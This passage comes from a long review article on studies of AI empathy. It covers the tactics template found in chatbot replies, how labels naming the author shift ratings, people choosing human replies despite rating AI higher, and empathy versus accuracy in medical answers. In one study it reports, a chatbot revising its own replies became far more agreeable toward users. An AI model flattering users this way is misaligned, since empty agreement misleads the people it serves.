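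Neither pooled figure is a good predictor of the next study's result. In the review by Howcroft and colleagues, the differences ranged from 0.99 in favour of dermatologists to 2.08 in favour of GPT-4, which was answering patients' complaints. About 97% of the variation between studies could not be explained by chance. Fourteen of the 15 studies used unvalidated measures, mostly a single question. The one study with a validated questionnaire found a difference of only 0.15, though it covered just four patient emails.

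A newer meta-analysis, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026), found a difference of 1.02. The result doesn't settle the matter, because the meta-analysis pooled only four studies and the review shares at least two studies with the one by Howcroft and colleagues.

### Ten tactics and a template

A rating doesn't show what the rater liked. Gueorguieva and colleagues coded the wording phrase by phrase to find what AI replies have in common. They collected 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Three models (GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5) wrote 303 replies, and 27 paid writers with psychology degrees wrote 290. Three coders then sorted the phrases into ten tactics. The letters in this table are the researchers' codes for the seven tactics in their template.

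| Tactic | Code | What the writer does |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional expression | X | Gives their own reaction, such as sorrow or surprise |
| Validation | V | Treats the person's feelings as normal or understandable |
| Paraphrasing | P | Restates the person's situation or feelings |
| Empowerment | E | Praises the person's effort, character or ability |
| Reappraisal | R | Offers a less painful way to see the situation |
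| Advice | A | Suggests something to do |
| Information | I | Gives facts or points to resources |
| Self-disclosure | | Describes a similar experience of their own |
| Questioning | | Asks about the person's feelings or situation |
| Assistance | | Offers to help personally |

The models nearly always used the same few tactics. Depending on the model, 97% to 100% of replies paraphrased the post, 90% to 96% validated the person's feelings, and 89% to 99% gave advice. Only 1% to 11% asked a question, and none described a personal experience. The human writers often paraphrased (91%) and gave advice (89%) too, but 17% of their replies described a personal experience.

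The models also put the tactics in a similar order. An invented reply to the mother whose daughter has the flu shows the pattern:

| Phrase | Code |
|---|---|
| "I'm so sorry." | X |
| "You've been up for two nights with a sick little girl," | P |
| "and anyone would be worn out." | V |
| "You're obviously a caring mum." | E |
| "Amoxicillin kills bacteria, and flu is a virus," | I |
| "so please don't give it to her." | A |
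| "That means you didn't let her down by not thinking of it sooner." | R |
| "Call the clinic when it opens, and get urgent help if she struggles to breathe." | A |

The last line contains two pieces of advice, but the researchers count a tactic once when it repeats without a break. The whole reply therefore becomes the sequence XPVEIARA. The template for such sequences is:

X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+ [VXER]+ [AIP]+ [VXER]+ [AIP]+

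A question mark means the writer may skip that step, and a plus sign means one or more of the tactics in the brackets, in any order. The reply may open with an emotional reaction, then paraphrases and validates. After an optional word of sympathy or praise, it gives advice and information, then alternates between comfort and practical help. A shorter reply also matches if it ends after the first block of advice or any later block, as the invented reply does.

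This template matched 83% to 90% of the models' replies and 40% of the human ones. In the model replies it matched, it covered 85% to 92% of the tactics. The researchers had built the template from these same replies, so they tested it again on 2,962 replies from newer versions of the models and 1,000 popular Reddit comments. It matched 60% to 83% of the models' replies and 6% of the comments. These later figures are less certain because a Claude model coded the tactics and was unreliable on some, including validation.

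The template allows seven of the ten tactics, in many orders. Much of the difference between models and people may come from the three tactics it leaves out. One of these is describing one's own experience, which 68% of the comments in the Reddit sample did. A comment that begins "My son had this last winter, and I nearly did the same thing" breaks the template at the first sentence, however kind it is. The codes also don't measure whether a reply is true. If the invented reply told the mother that amoxicillin kills flu viruses and that she should start it now, the sequence would still be XPVEIARA.

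### Whether the template raises the ratings

Gueorguieva and colleagues had 500 people rate the replies from the first sample for empathy without knowing who had written them. The three models averaged 4.14 to 4.20 out of 5, and the human writers averaged 3.71. The researchers suggest that the models do well because they have learned a template that people like, but they call their study descriptive and don't recommend the template. They didn't experimentally vary the template, so they can't tell whether it caused the higher scores.

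About 86% of the models' replies match the template, compared with 40% of the human replies, a difference of 46 percentage points. The models' average score is 0.46 points higher. If the template were the only reason, a matching reply would have to score about one point higher than a non-matching reply, whoever wrote it. The human replies that match would then average about 4.3 and the others about 3.3, a large difference on a five-point scale. The researchers could check this prediction without collecting new data, because they have ratings and codes for the same replies.

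Even if the prediction held, people who write in this order might also write better in other ways, so researchers would need to experiment with edited replies. In the reply to the mother, they could move the advice to the front, cut "anyone would be worn out", or replace the praise with a question about how her daughter is breathing. If they kept the length and the facts the same, any change in the ratings would come from the edit.

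To explain why raters found the AI more compassionate, Ovsyannikova and colleagues also had participants in their fourth experiment score how understanding, validating and caring each reply was. The AI scored higher than the crisis responders on all three, with the largest gap on caring (3.24 against 2.69). These scores statistically accounted for part of the AI's lead in compassion. But the same people gave both sets of scores to the same replies, so a good general impression of a reply could have raised all its scores.

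Raters may have given AI credit for questions it never asked. Ovsyannikova and colleagues conclude from the scores for understanding that the AI asked for more details than the human responders did. But Gueorguieva and colleagues coded replies from GPT-4 Turbo and found that only 6% contained a question. The two teams prompted their models differently, so the findings could both be right.

The study of relationship advice suggests that raters distinguish between some kinds of empathy. GPT-4 scored higher than the human writers on detecting the person's emotional state and, by a smaller margin, on seeming motivated to engage with them. The human writers scored slightly higher on whether the author "seems to experience similar emotions or situations", though that gap could be due to chance. This fits what Gueorguieva and colleagues found, because readers have little reason to think a writer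 has had a similar experience if the writer never mentions one.

Festor and colleagues used only the 50 pieces of advice from each side that earlier readers had judged most likely to be human, and GPT-4 had been told to sound human. GPT-4's lead therefore didn't depend on an obvious chatbot style. Nobody coded these texts for tactics, so they may still have followed the template.

### Length, effort and the human writers

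AI replies are often longer than human ones, and raters may reward length. Howcroft and colleagues point to two studies in which shorter AI replies seemed less empathic. In one, medical students rated answers to questions about breast reconstruction. ChatGPT's full answers scored significantly higher than those of the surgeons and their staff, but its brief answers didn't. The study was small, so the brief answers may still have been somewhat better.

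Length can't explain the results of Gueorguieva and colleagues. Their human writers averaged 234 words and Llama averaged 147, yet Llama scored 0.43 points higher. The researchers counted about 5.2 tactics per 100 words in the human replies and 6.6 to 7.1 in the models' replies. Consecutive uses of the same tactic counted once, so the models switched more often between comforting, restating and advising. Raters might like this density of tactics regardless of their order, which would be a different explanation from the template.

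Apparent effort is harder to measure. Gueorguieva and colleagues note that readers may take a long message as a sign of concern. A rater who assumes that a person wrote a detailed reply to the mother will probably imagine them spending ten minutes on it, even if a model produced it in seconds. Researchers could test the effect of apparent effort by showing raters the same reply with different stated writing times.

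Which humans the AI is compared with matters at least as much. Howcroft and colleagues found only two studies in which clinicians replied to their own patients with access to their records. One favoured the AI by 0.48 and the other favoured the clinicians by 0.99, so the AI did worse than average in both. The AI's lead was 1.91 in a study where doctors had answered strangers on social media. Doctors who know a patient can refer to last month's appointment, which a model with only the message can't do. However, two studies are too few to establish that knowing the patient reduces the AI's lead, and the one that favoured the clinicians used the older GPT-3.5.

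The paid writers in the study by Gueorguieva and colleagues had a different disadvantage. The researchers told them to write as a close friend and not to feel pressured to write a long reply, but told the models to act as a peer supporter and write something "appropriate and empathic". A close friend might tease the mother about playing doctor, and she might love it, but a rater who doesn't know about the friendship could find it rude. The writers also produced 10 to 17 replies each in a task of up to two hours. The researchers couldn't rule out that a few writers used AI, which would have made the gap look smaller than it is.

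Mark Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth College, offers an explanation that applies to any human comparison group. He told the Association for Psychological Science that a model's reply is like the average of many people's guesses at a cow's weight, which is usually more accurate than most of the individual guesses. A model that has learned from millions of comforting messages similarly leaves out the odd remarks that spoil some of them.

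If Thornton is right, AI replies should get higher ratings largely because few of them are bad. The advice study offers some support, since scores for detecting the person's emotional state varied less for GPT-4's advice (standard deviation 0.88) than for the human advice (1.17). Some of that difference comes from the scale, because scores that average above 4 have little room to spread upwards. Thornton's explanation doesn't settle whether the best human replies are better than the AI's, although in *HEART* the "Best Human" entry ranked below GPT-5.

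The AI's lead was also larger for bad experiences than for good ones in all four experiments by Ovsyannikova and colleagues. In the first, it was 0.85 points for bad and 0.32 for good. The researchers suggest that people associate empathy mainly with suffering. The tactics may also suit bad experiences better, since someone who has just won a scholarship doesn't need reassurance or a list of coping strategies. A study that uses only sad messages will therefore probably overstate the AI's lead in ordinary conversation.

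### What raters of single replies can't notice

Each rater in the study by Gueorguieva and colleagues saw four to eight replies to different posts, from a mixture of writers. The researchers expect that someone who regularly uses one chatbot would eventually notice the template, even though each reply refers to what the user has just said. They didn't test this, and most studies are too short to test it.

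Hong, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *MATE*, looked at longer conversations. In their first study, 29 young adults in Korea took turns with GPT-4o answering 33 increasingly personal questions, in three stages of about 15 minutes each. In interviews afterwards, participants often complained that the chatbot agreed with everything and didn't engage with what they had told it.

One participant wrote that staying at home during the pandemic had made them depressed and the time off afterwards had been difficult too. GPT-4o replied that it "sounds like you've been through a lot", said it was glad about the participant's club activities, and asked whether to move on to the next question. The participants had seen many replies like this and found them hollow, though a rater with a checklist could credit this one with validation and paraphrasing.

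Hong and colleagues then tried to fix the problem. In a test with 53 new participants, the model criticised and rewrote each reply before sending it, to make the tone more natural and to offer empathy only where it fitted. The tone improved, but expressions of agreement also became 98% more frequent when the chatbot's persona resembled the participant's personality, and 25% more frequent when it was the opposite. A developer who asked raters only whether the replies sounded natural would have missed this increase in agreement.

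The evidence comes from one model and two groups of young adults, and the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the original or the rewritten version. There was also no human partner for comparison, and a person might give some hollow replies too during forty-five minutes of set questions with a stranger.

Regular users could also come to like the template. Gueorguieva and colleagues raise the possibility that people will grow used to it and start to expect it from each other. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations might also learn that one user wants advice and another wants to be asked questions. To find out how ratings change with regular use, researchers would need the same people to write to one chatbot for several weeks and rate its replies, while a second group did the same with one human supporter. If the chatbot's scores started higher and then fell faster than the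 human's, ratings of single replies would have overstated how empathic it seems to the people who use it most.

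## Checking ratings against source labels, choices and outcomes

A hospital that picks a chatbot because raters found it caring presumably expects that patients will still find it caring once they know it is a chatbot, will be willing to use it, and will be better off afterwards. Researchers have tested all three expectations, but the evidence on the first two is much better than the evidence on whether patients benefit.

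### Separating the text from the label

Suppose the mother whose daughter has the flu gets two replies, one marked "written by a nurse" and the other "written by AI". Both labels are true, and she prefers the nurse's reply. She may like the nurse's words better, or she may just like hearing from a nurse. Asking a thousand more mothers wouldn't show which, because the words and the label always change together.

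Researchers can solve this problem with a crossed design, in which each reply appears under both labels. Some people read the nurse's words labeled as AI's, and others read the AI's words labeled as the nurse's. Researchers can then measure the effect of the text by comparing ratings of the two replies under the same label, and the effect of belief about the author by comparing ratings of one reply under both labels.

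Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, used this design with 65 questions from a Reddit forum where doctors answer strangers. The doctors' and ChatGPT's answers came from an earlier study by John Ayers and colleagues. Each of 1,454 participants read one question and one answer, imagined being the patient, and rated the answer's empathy from 1 to 5. The table gives the average ratings.

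| | Told a chatbot wrote it | Told a physician wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's answer | 3.30 | 3.65 |
| Physician's answer | 2.33 | 2.58 |

Participants rated the chatbot's answers higher than the physicians' by 0.97 points under the chatbot label and 1.07 under the physician label, or 1.02 on average. The physician label raised ratings by 0.35 points for the chatbot's answers and 0.25 for the physicians', or 0.30 on average. The text therefore affected ratings more than three times as much as the label. The label shifted ratings of both kinds of answer by about the same amount, so it didn't change which kind participants preferred.

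A study that used only true labels would have produced just two of these averages, 3.30 and 2.58. Their difference, 0.72, is the effect of the text minus the effect of the label. It understates how much participants preferred the chatbot's wording, but it is the right figure for a hospital that plans to label responses truthfully.

Ratings of quality and trust followed the same pattern, although nobody checked whether the answers were correct. The label affected trust ratings more (0.36 points) than quality ratings (0.19 points).

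The effect of the label is less certain than the effect of the text. Ruben and colleagues recruited 2,484 people and excluded those who failed an attention check, couldn't summarise the question or couldn't say which author they had been told about. This left 978 people who had been told "physician" and 476 who had been told "chatbot". If people in the chatbot groups failed the checks more often, random assignment would no longer guarantee that the groups were alike, because those who remained may have been more attentive or had stronger views about AI.

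In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) studied people who received replies, and measured the effect of the text separately from the effect of its label. Participants described a complex situation in their own lives and received a reply from Bing Chat or from a person. The AI's replies made them feel more heard than the human replies did, but believing that a reply came from AI made them feel less heard. According to Ovsyannikova and colleagues, the two effects roughly cancelled out, and participants felt equally heard by AI and by people when the labels were accurate.

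In another case, the source label seems to have affected ratings more than the text did. PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* describes a study in which readers rated AI therapy transcripts above human ones until they learned who had produced each, then rated the human ones higher. Ratings of factual correctness also shifted toward the humans, even though the facts in the transcripts were the same. Whether AI keeps its lead after disclosure probably depends on how good the human replies are. The forum doctors' answers scored so low that the chatbot could lose points and still be rated higher.

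### Which kinds of empathy lose most

In the nine studies by Rubin and colleagues, AI wrote all the replies, so any difference in ratings came from the label. Participants also felt more positive and fewer negative emotions when a reply was labeled as human. These effects held across different reply lengths, delays and models.

In one set of studies, researchers prompted the AI to emphasise one kind of empathy at a time. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, replies that showed an understanding of the person's feelings scored almost the same whether they were labelled as human or AI. Replies that claimed to share those feelings or to care about the person scored lower when participants thought AI had written them. An AI label should therefore lower the rating of "Two nights without sleep would make anyone doubt themselves"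 less than the rating of "My heart aches for you."

Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated one of the studies with a newer model and 272 participants. The human label raised empathy ratings by 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 in the original. With so few participants, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7, so this doesn't show that the effect has grown. The gap was again clear for shared feeling and care, but not for understanding. Zhao found no clear sign that suspecting AI help lowered the ratings of "human" replies, though the sample may have been too small to detect it.

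Some evidence points to a weaker label effect. Festor and colleagues also varied the text and its label independently, and asked people to rate relationship advice. In their first experiment, the label made no significant difference to any rating, but 288 of the 931 people who started couldn't correctly recall the label. In the second, which showed the label and an icon on every page, the AI label lowered overall quality ratings by 0.31 points out of 5 and emotional empathy ratings by 0.33. It had no significant effect on the other two kinds of empathy at the researchers' threshold of p < 0.01, though both differences would have been significant at the usual p < 0.05.

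Festor and colleagues suggest several reasons why they found less bias against AI than earlier studies did. They measured each kind of empathy with a single question, they chose texts that readers had found especially human, and people may be getting used to AI. Their participants were also judging advice about someone else's breakup, while those in the studies by Rubin and colleagues read replies to their own troubles.

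A lower score under the AI label is sometimes justified. The emotional empathy question was about the author's own feelings and experiences, so a rater who learns that the author is an AI has a good reason to lower that score. But whether a reply correctly identifies what the person feels depends only on its words. Researchers should decide whether each question is about the text or its author before they choose a label.

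Many messages now have both a human and an AI author. For *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues had 261 people in Japan read messages and rate the supposed human author. The researchers then told participants that AI had generated or edited a stated percentage of the text, from 0 to 100, and asked them to rate the author again. AI had actually written every message, apart from minor corrections.

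After the disclosure, readers generally saw the author as less caring, trustworthy, competent and likable. The drops were largest for social and interpersonal writing, such as a letter of encouragement to a friend in hospital. Readers who knew more about AI were more tolerant. The drops could be exaggerated, because readers were asked the same questions again straight after the disclosure and may have thought their answers were supposed to change. Still, the finding is a concern for nurses who plan to send AI drafts under their own names.

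### Choosing a human despite higher ratings for AI

People rate a reply after reading it, but in ordinary life they first choose whom to turn to. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) measured that choice in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*. In three of their four studies, participants imagined situations such as going to tell their father how much they cared about him and finding that he had died in his sleep. For each situation, they chose between a deck of cards marked "HUMAN" and one marked "AI", then rated a reply that actually came from the source they chose. In the fourth study, they described six situations from their own lives, chose a source for each, and later received replies to one or two of them.

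| Study | Participants | Choices of a human | People who mostly chose AI | AI's lead in ratings (seven-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Imagined situations | 152 | 57.1% | 25.0% | 0.89 |
| 2. Imagined situations | 196 | 57.8% | 16.3% | 0.83 |
| 3. Imagined situations, better human replies | 195 | 62.1% | 11.3% | 0.18 |
| 4. Own situations | 148 | 58.4% | 25.7% | 0.26 |

In all four studies, participants chose humans more often but rated AI higher. AI was rated higher for overall quality in the first study and for empathy in the other three. The preference for humans was mild, at 11 or 12 choices out of 20 in the first two studies.

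In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Cameron says that "some subset of the population" wants AI empathy. The second study provides no evidence of such a group. If every participant had a 58% chance of picking the human deck each time, about 18% would still have chosen AI more often by luck, and the actual figure was 16.3%. For the first and fourth studies, the same calculation gives 19% and 20%, somewhat below the actual 25% and 26%. Some participants in those two studies probably had a lasting preference for AI, but the percentages don't show how many.

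The choices and ratings don't contradict each other. Participants chose a source before reading a reply, so their choices reflect what they expected from each source. They gave their ratings afterwards, so those reflect both their expectations and the reply itself. Participants who always chose humans never rated an AI reply. In the fourth study, a participant might have asked AI about a missed promotion and a person about a divorce, so the two ratings would be for replies to different problems.

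The psychologist Anat Perry has argued that human empathy matters partly because it demands something of the person giving it, so Wenger and colleagues looked at effort as an explanation. Participants rated replies as more empathetic when they saw more effort in them. In the second study, each extra point of perceived effort was associated with one extra point of empathy for human replies and 0.59 points for AI replies.

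However, participants in all four studies thought the AI put in more effort than the humans. Some may have answered as if the AI were a person, or they may have judged effort from the text. In the study of forum answers, trained coders who didn't know who wrote each answer rated how hurried it seemed, giving the physicians 2.42 out of 3 and the chatbot 1.11. Perceived effort may help explain AI's high ratings, but it can't explain why people still preferred to hear from humans.

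The preference may have little to do with empathy. People are also reluctant to take advice from AI about dating and moral dilemmas, and Wenger and colleagues think their results could reflect this wider aversion.

People may also value another person's attention regardless of what that person writes. Rubin and colleagues let participants choose between an immediate AI reply and a human one that took longer. Many chose to wait because they expected a person to understand them better, share their feelings, care more and make them less lonely. Those who chose AI mostly wanted a quick answer or were curious. Some participants even chose to wait for a person to read what they had written without replying, a benefit that ratings of replies can't measure.

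All the human writers in Wenger and colleagues' studies were strangers to the participants. Cameron suggests that people might accept clumsier empathy from a best friend. Wenger adds that in real life there is often no human to choose, and that AI empathy may be most valuable then.

### Whether more empathy leads to better outcomes

In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more empathic chatbot helps people exercise more. They built three versions of a WhatsApp coach, all using GPT-4o. They told the non-empathetic version not to express empathy and let the standard version respond as GPT-4o normally does. The empathetic version looked for cues such as "I could have done better" and responded as health professionals tend to. Participants talked to the coach every two days for six weeks, and the researchers switched versions each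 week.

Participants struggled to tell the three versions of the chatbot apart. The average weekly empathy ratings were 4.62 for the non-empathetic version, 4.79 for the standard one and 4.96 for the empathetic one, and the differences weren't significant. Some participants rated the non-empathetic version the most empathetic. One participant said in an interview that they "did not really care about it being empathetic", because the chatbot was meant to get people moving.

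Some results still suggested that empathy helped. Participants' intention to follow the advice, and their confidence that they could, improved faster with the empathetic version than with the non-empathetic one. The difference was only about 0.011 points a day on a five-point scale, or less than a tenth of a point over a week. On average, the non-empathetic version scored slightly higher for intention (4.36 against 4.23) and usefulness (4.06 against 3.87), though these gaps could easily be due to chance.

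The researchers also had an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, score 237 conversations on the three parts of EPITOME. The non-empathetic version scored lowest on all three, and the other two versions didn't differ significantly from each other. Users tended to report more useful advice (a rank correlation of 0.25), a stronger intention to follow it (0.16) and more confidence (0.14) in conversations that scored higher for emotional reactions. Li and colleagues suggest that a warm tone can influence people who don't consciously notice it.

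These correlations are weak, and they don't show that empathy caused the benefit. A user who writes openly about a bad week gives the chatbot more opportunity to respond with empathy, and may also be more committed to the programme. The empathetic version could also lead to longer conversations. Many of the 237 conversations came from the same few people, so they provide less evidence than conversations with 237 different people would.

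Using an LLM judge adds another uncertainty. The researchers chose Gemini because of results reported by Kumar and colleagues, who had tested it only on replies written by people. The judge's score also doesn't measure how empathetic users found the chatbot. Users' own ratings barely differed between versions, so the study gives little reason to think that a chatbot that users rate as more empathetic would be a better coach.

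The study is also very small. Of the 33 people who started, the researchers analysed survey answers from 13, ten of them women. Self-reported step counts averaged 4,741 a day with the non-empathetic version, 5,217 with the standard one and 4,885 with the empathetic one, and none of these differences was significant. Half of the people who dropped out had last used the non-empathetic version, a third the standard one and a sixth the empathetic one. If these shares cover all 18 people who didn't finish, they represent nine, six and three people, and a split that uneven could easily happen by chance.

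A stronger trial would give each person one version throughout and record step counts automatically. It would also collect empathy ratings from users and from third-party raters who don't know which version each user had, to see whether either set of ratings predicts who exercises more. In a trial of medical advice, the outcome could be whether parents follow the correct treatment.

### When to hide the source and when to reveal it

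Researchers who want to know which wording seems more empathic should hide the source, although raters may still guess at it. In Festor and colleagues' first experiment, the AI's advice scored 4.08 for quality from a group told nothing about who wrote it, 4.13 under a human label and 3.91 under an AI label. These differences were small and not significant, but they suggest that readers may assume a person wrote the text unless told otherwise. If so, blinded ratings will be somewhat higher than those users would give a service that tells them it is an AI.

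To predict how people will respond to a real service, researchers should reveal the source in the same words the service will use. The labels "Written by AI" and "drafted by AI and checked by your nurse" could produce different ratings.

A crossed design answers both questions, but it requires more participants and misleads some of them about who wrote the responses. Ethics boards usually expect researchers to tell participants the truth afterwards. Nakano and colleagues also let participants withdraw with full pay after learning the study's real purpose, and three of 264 did.

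Any rating study should report whether raters knew the source of the replies, the exact wording of the label, and how many raters remembered it. It should also give the results with and without the raters who didn't remember it. Blinded studies should ask raters at the end who they think wrote the replies.

A clinic that wants a chatbot to answer parents' messages at night could use all of these methods in turn. It could first use blinded ratings to choose between two versions of the chatbot, then show parents replies from the higher-rated version, labeled as written by AI. Finally, it could let parents choose between an immediate AI reply and a nurse's reply in the morning. If most of them wait for the nurse, the clinic may not need the chatbot, even if its replies were rated highly.

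## Rating empathy and accuracy side by side

Parents may like a chatbot that gives bad advice, so a clinic also needs to know whether the chatbot's answers are correct. Medical researchers often have the same answers rated for both empathy and accuracy, usually in studies that compare a chatbot with doctors. The chatbot often scores higher on both, which can lead people to treat one rating as a guide to the other.

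### What "quality" covered in the Reddit study

Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, randomly selected 195 questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where doctors answer users' medical questions. They put each question to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5. Three members of a team of health professionals compared each ChatGPT answer with a physician's, without knowing which was which. The raters chose the better answer and scored both from 1 to 5 for "the quality of information provided" and "the empathy or bedside manner provided".

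| | ChatGPT | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Mean quality | 4.13 | 3.26 |
| Good or very good quality | 78.5% | 22.1% |
| Mean empathy | 3.65 | 2.15 |
| Empathetic or very empathetic | 45.1% | 4.6% |
| Mean length in words | 211 | 52 |

The evaluators preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of 585 judgements. They also rated its answers empathetic almost ten times as often as the physicians' answers, but this ratio depends on the cut-off. The study counted an answer as empathetic if its three scores averaged at least 4. With a cut-off of 3 ("moderately empathetic"), 85.1% of ChatGPT's answers and 19.5% of the physicians' count as empathetic, a ratio of about four to one.

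The evaluators didn't score accuracy separately. Ayers and colleagues say that the evaluators considered it as part of quality and of their overall preference. A quality score of 4 could therefore mean that an answer was correct but thin, or thorough but with a small mistake. The evaluators also co-wrote the paper, which could have affected their judgement even though they didn't know who had written each answer.

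Quality and empathy scores had a correlation of 0.59 for the physicians' answers and 0.32 for ChatGPT's, which means the two scores shared about 35% of their variation for physicians and 10% for ChatGPT. Length probably explains some of the difference. A quarter of the physicians' answers had 17 words or fewer, which leaves little room for sympathy or information, and their longer answers scored higher on both quality and empathy. Nearly all of ChatGPT's answers were long. Ruben and colleagues had coders examine answers from this study and found more validation and more biomedical information in ChatGPT's than in the physicians'.

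The evaluators' preferences didn't always follow their scores. One person had hit their head on a metal bar and asked whether to see a doctor. The physician listed the warning signs and said to rush to the emergency room if any appeared within 24 hours. This answer scored higher than ChatGPT's for quality (4.67 against 4.33) but much lower for empathy (2.33 against 4.67). All three evaluators preferred ChatGPT's answer. On a question about a lingering cough, ChatGPT scored slightly higher for both quality and empathy, but two of the three evaluators preferred the physician's answer.

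### Scoring accuracy separately

In *Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Cancer Questions From Social Media*, Chen, Parsa and colleagues (2024) did score accuracy separately. They took 200 cancer questions from the same forum and told three chatbots to keep their answers to about 125 words, the average length of the physicians' answers. Cancer and palliative care specialists rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing whether a physician or a chatbot had written them.

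| | Physicians | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical accuracy | 3.16 | 3.31 | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Empathy | 2.43 | 3.17 | 3.28 | 3.62 |

All three chatbots outscored the physicians by more on empathy than on accuracy. GPT-3.5 led by 0.74 points on empathy, but its 0.15-point lead on accuracy wasn't significant. GPT-4 and Claude were almost equally accurate, but Claude scored 0.34 points higher on empathy. Claude's responses exceeded the length limit, averaging 198 words, so some of its advantage may come from writing more.

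Accuracy and empathy ratings can also differ for newer models. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026) had clinicians rate ten qualities of an answer separately, including accuracy and empathy. Four doctors assessed answers to 50 recent r/AskDocs questions. They agreed that GPT-5's answers were accurate in more than 90% of ratings, and that they were empathetic in fewer than 90%. On 20 pharmacy questions written for health professionals, GPT-5 passed 90% for empathy but not for accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 90% for both qualities on both sets of questions.

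The type of question, rather than kinder replies, may explain why GPT-5 scored higher for empathy when answering pharmacists. A textbook question expresses few feelings that a reply could overlook, so raters can mistake an ordinary polite answer for an empathetic one. The pharmacy questions may also have been harder to answer correctly. Different raters assessed the two sets, and raters in the study often disagreed, so small differences between these percentages mean little.

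In that study, the physicians' forum replies received at least 45% negative ratings for nine of the ten qualities. But replies that doctors write to strangers for free are a weak standard for accuracy. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) used a stronger one in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*. They took 70 questions that health professionals had sent to a drug information centre at a German university hospital, where a senior physician approves every answer. Three evaluators, with 1, 4 and 23 years of medical experience, compared the centre's answers with GPT-3.5's.

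All three evaluators preferred the physicians' answers and found factual errors more often in GPT-3.5's. The least experienced evaluator gave the physicians a median quality score of 5 and GPT-3.5 a 2, on a five-point scale modelled on the one in the Reddit study, where the same model had easily outperformed the forum doctors. The drug information centre study didn't measure empathy, so it can't show whether GPT-3.5 would have kept its lead on that measure.

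### When patients do the rating

The raters in these studies were all health professionals, but Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues (2024) also asked patients in *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*. They took 100 questions from a German website where specialists answer the public, and had GPT-4 answer them too. Sixty-four patients rated answers from 1 to 5 on two questions: "How empathetic or friendly would you rate the response to the question?" and "Would the response to this question have helped you?" Three physicians from the relevant specialty rated answers on the same two questions, scored each answer's correctness and said whether it contained potentially harmful advice.

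| | GPT-4 | Website's specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy, rated by patients | 4.18 | 2.70 |
| Usefulness, rated by patients | 4.04 | 2.98 |
| Empathy, rated by physicians | 4.49 | 3.07 |
| Correctness, rated by physicians | 4.51 | 3.55 |

GPT-4 did better on every score here. The patients were third-party raters, since other people had written the questions. The first rating question combines empathy with friendliness, so it partly measures warmth.

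Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages*, got a very different result from patients. They collected 4,257 records of written consultations between cancer patients and 17 oncologists in China. In 2,364 records, the patient wanted an explanation, for example of a scan result, and in the other 1,893, help with a treatment decision. GPT-4 answered the same messages. A panel of three oncologists judged all the answers, and two members of a panel of 20 cancer patients rated each record.

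| | Explanations: oncologists' answers | Explanations: GPT-4's answers | Decisions: oncologists' answers | Decisions: GPT-4's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully accurate (oncologist panel) | 95.1% | 92.4% | 98.0% | 96.9% |
| Fully complete (oncologist panel) | 93.6% | 97.3% | 96.9% | 97.6% |
| Great or excellent empathy (oncologist panel) | 6.4% | 76.2% | 30.2% | 47.2% |
| Great or excellent empathy (patient panel) | 61.6% | 56.8% | 70.3% | 16.9% |
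| At least moderately complete (patient panel) | 84.3% | 94.8% | 88.1% | 64.7% |
| At least moderately trustworthy (patient panel) | 77.5% | 77.6% | 93.3% | 50.7% |

On questions asking for explanations, the patients gave both GPT-4 and the oncologists a median empathy score of 4 out of 5 and trusted them about equally. On questions about decisions, GPT-4's median fell to 2 while the oncologists' stayed at 4, and the patients found GPT-4's answers much less complete and trustworthy. The oncologist panel disagreed with the patients about empathy on both kinds of question. It also considered GPT-4's answers to the decision questions about as complete as those the oncologists wrote.

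The patients' trust didn't follow the oncologists' judgments of accuracy. GPT-4 was behind the doctors in accuracy by 2.7 percentage points on explanations and 1.1 on decisions, yet it lost the patients' trust only on decisions. The paper reports a significant difference in accuracy for decisions but not for explanations, which is hard to reconcile with its own counts.

Bai and colleagues suggest that the oncologist panel took GPT-4's extra material, such as words of comfort and lifestyle tips, as a sign of empathy, but that it made the main point hard for patients to find. Another possible reason is that the doctors already knew many of these patients. If a chemotherapy patient wrote only that they felt sick and asked what to do, GPT-4 might suggest a change of diet, while their oncologist would think of the chemotherapy. GPT-4 couldn't ask for the missing details. A patient could reasonably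 distrust such an answer even if everything in it was true.

Each patient rated about 426 records, with two sets of answers in each, and two of the oncologists each assessed all 4,257 records. Raters with this much to read may tire and judge by length or style, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the large gaps.

In their July 2026 review, Richter and colleagues found more studies in which empathy scores diverged from other scores. In a Chinese study of questions about autism, ChatGPT scored highest for empathy, but physicians scored higher for usefulness (3.54 against 3.40) and evaluators preferred the physicians' answers more often. Accuracy scores were nearly equal. In a study of inflammatory bowel disease, ChatGPT and the specialists scored about the same for empathy and accuracy, but ChatGPT's answers were more complete. In a third study, 1,133 people with multiple sclerosis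 rated ChatGPT as slightly more empathetic than neurologists but were no more satisfied with its answers.

The review can't show how often high empathy and high accuracy go together. It excluded studies that measured only accuracy, and it pooled the empathy results but only described the accuracy results. Its search ended in March 2025, so most of the models it covers are versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

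### What lay raters can detect

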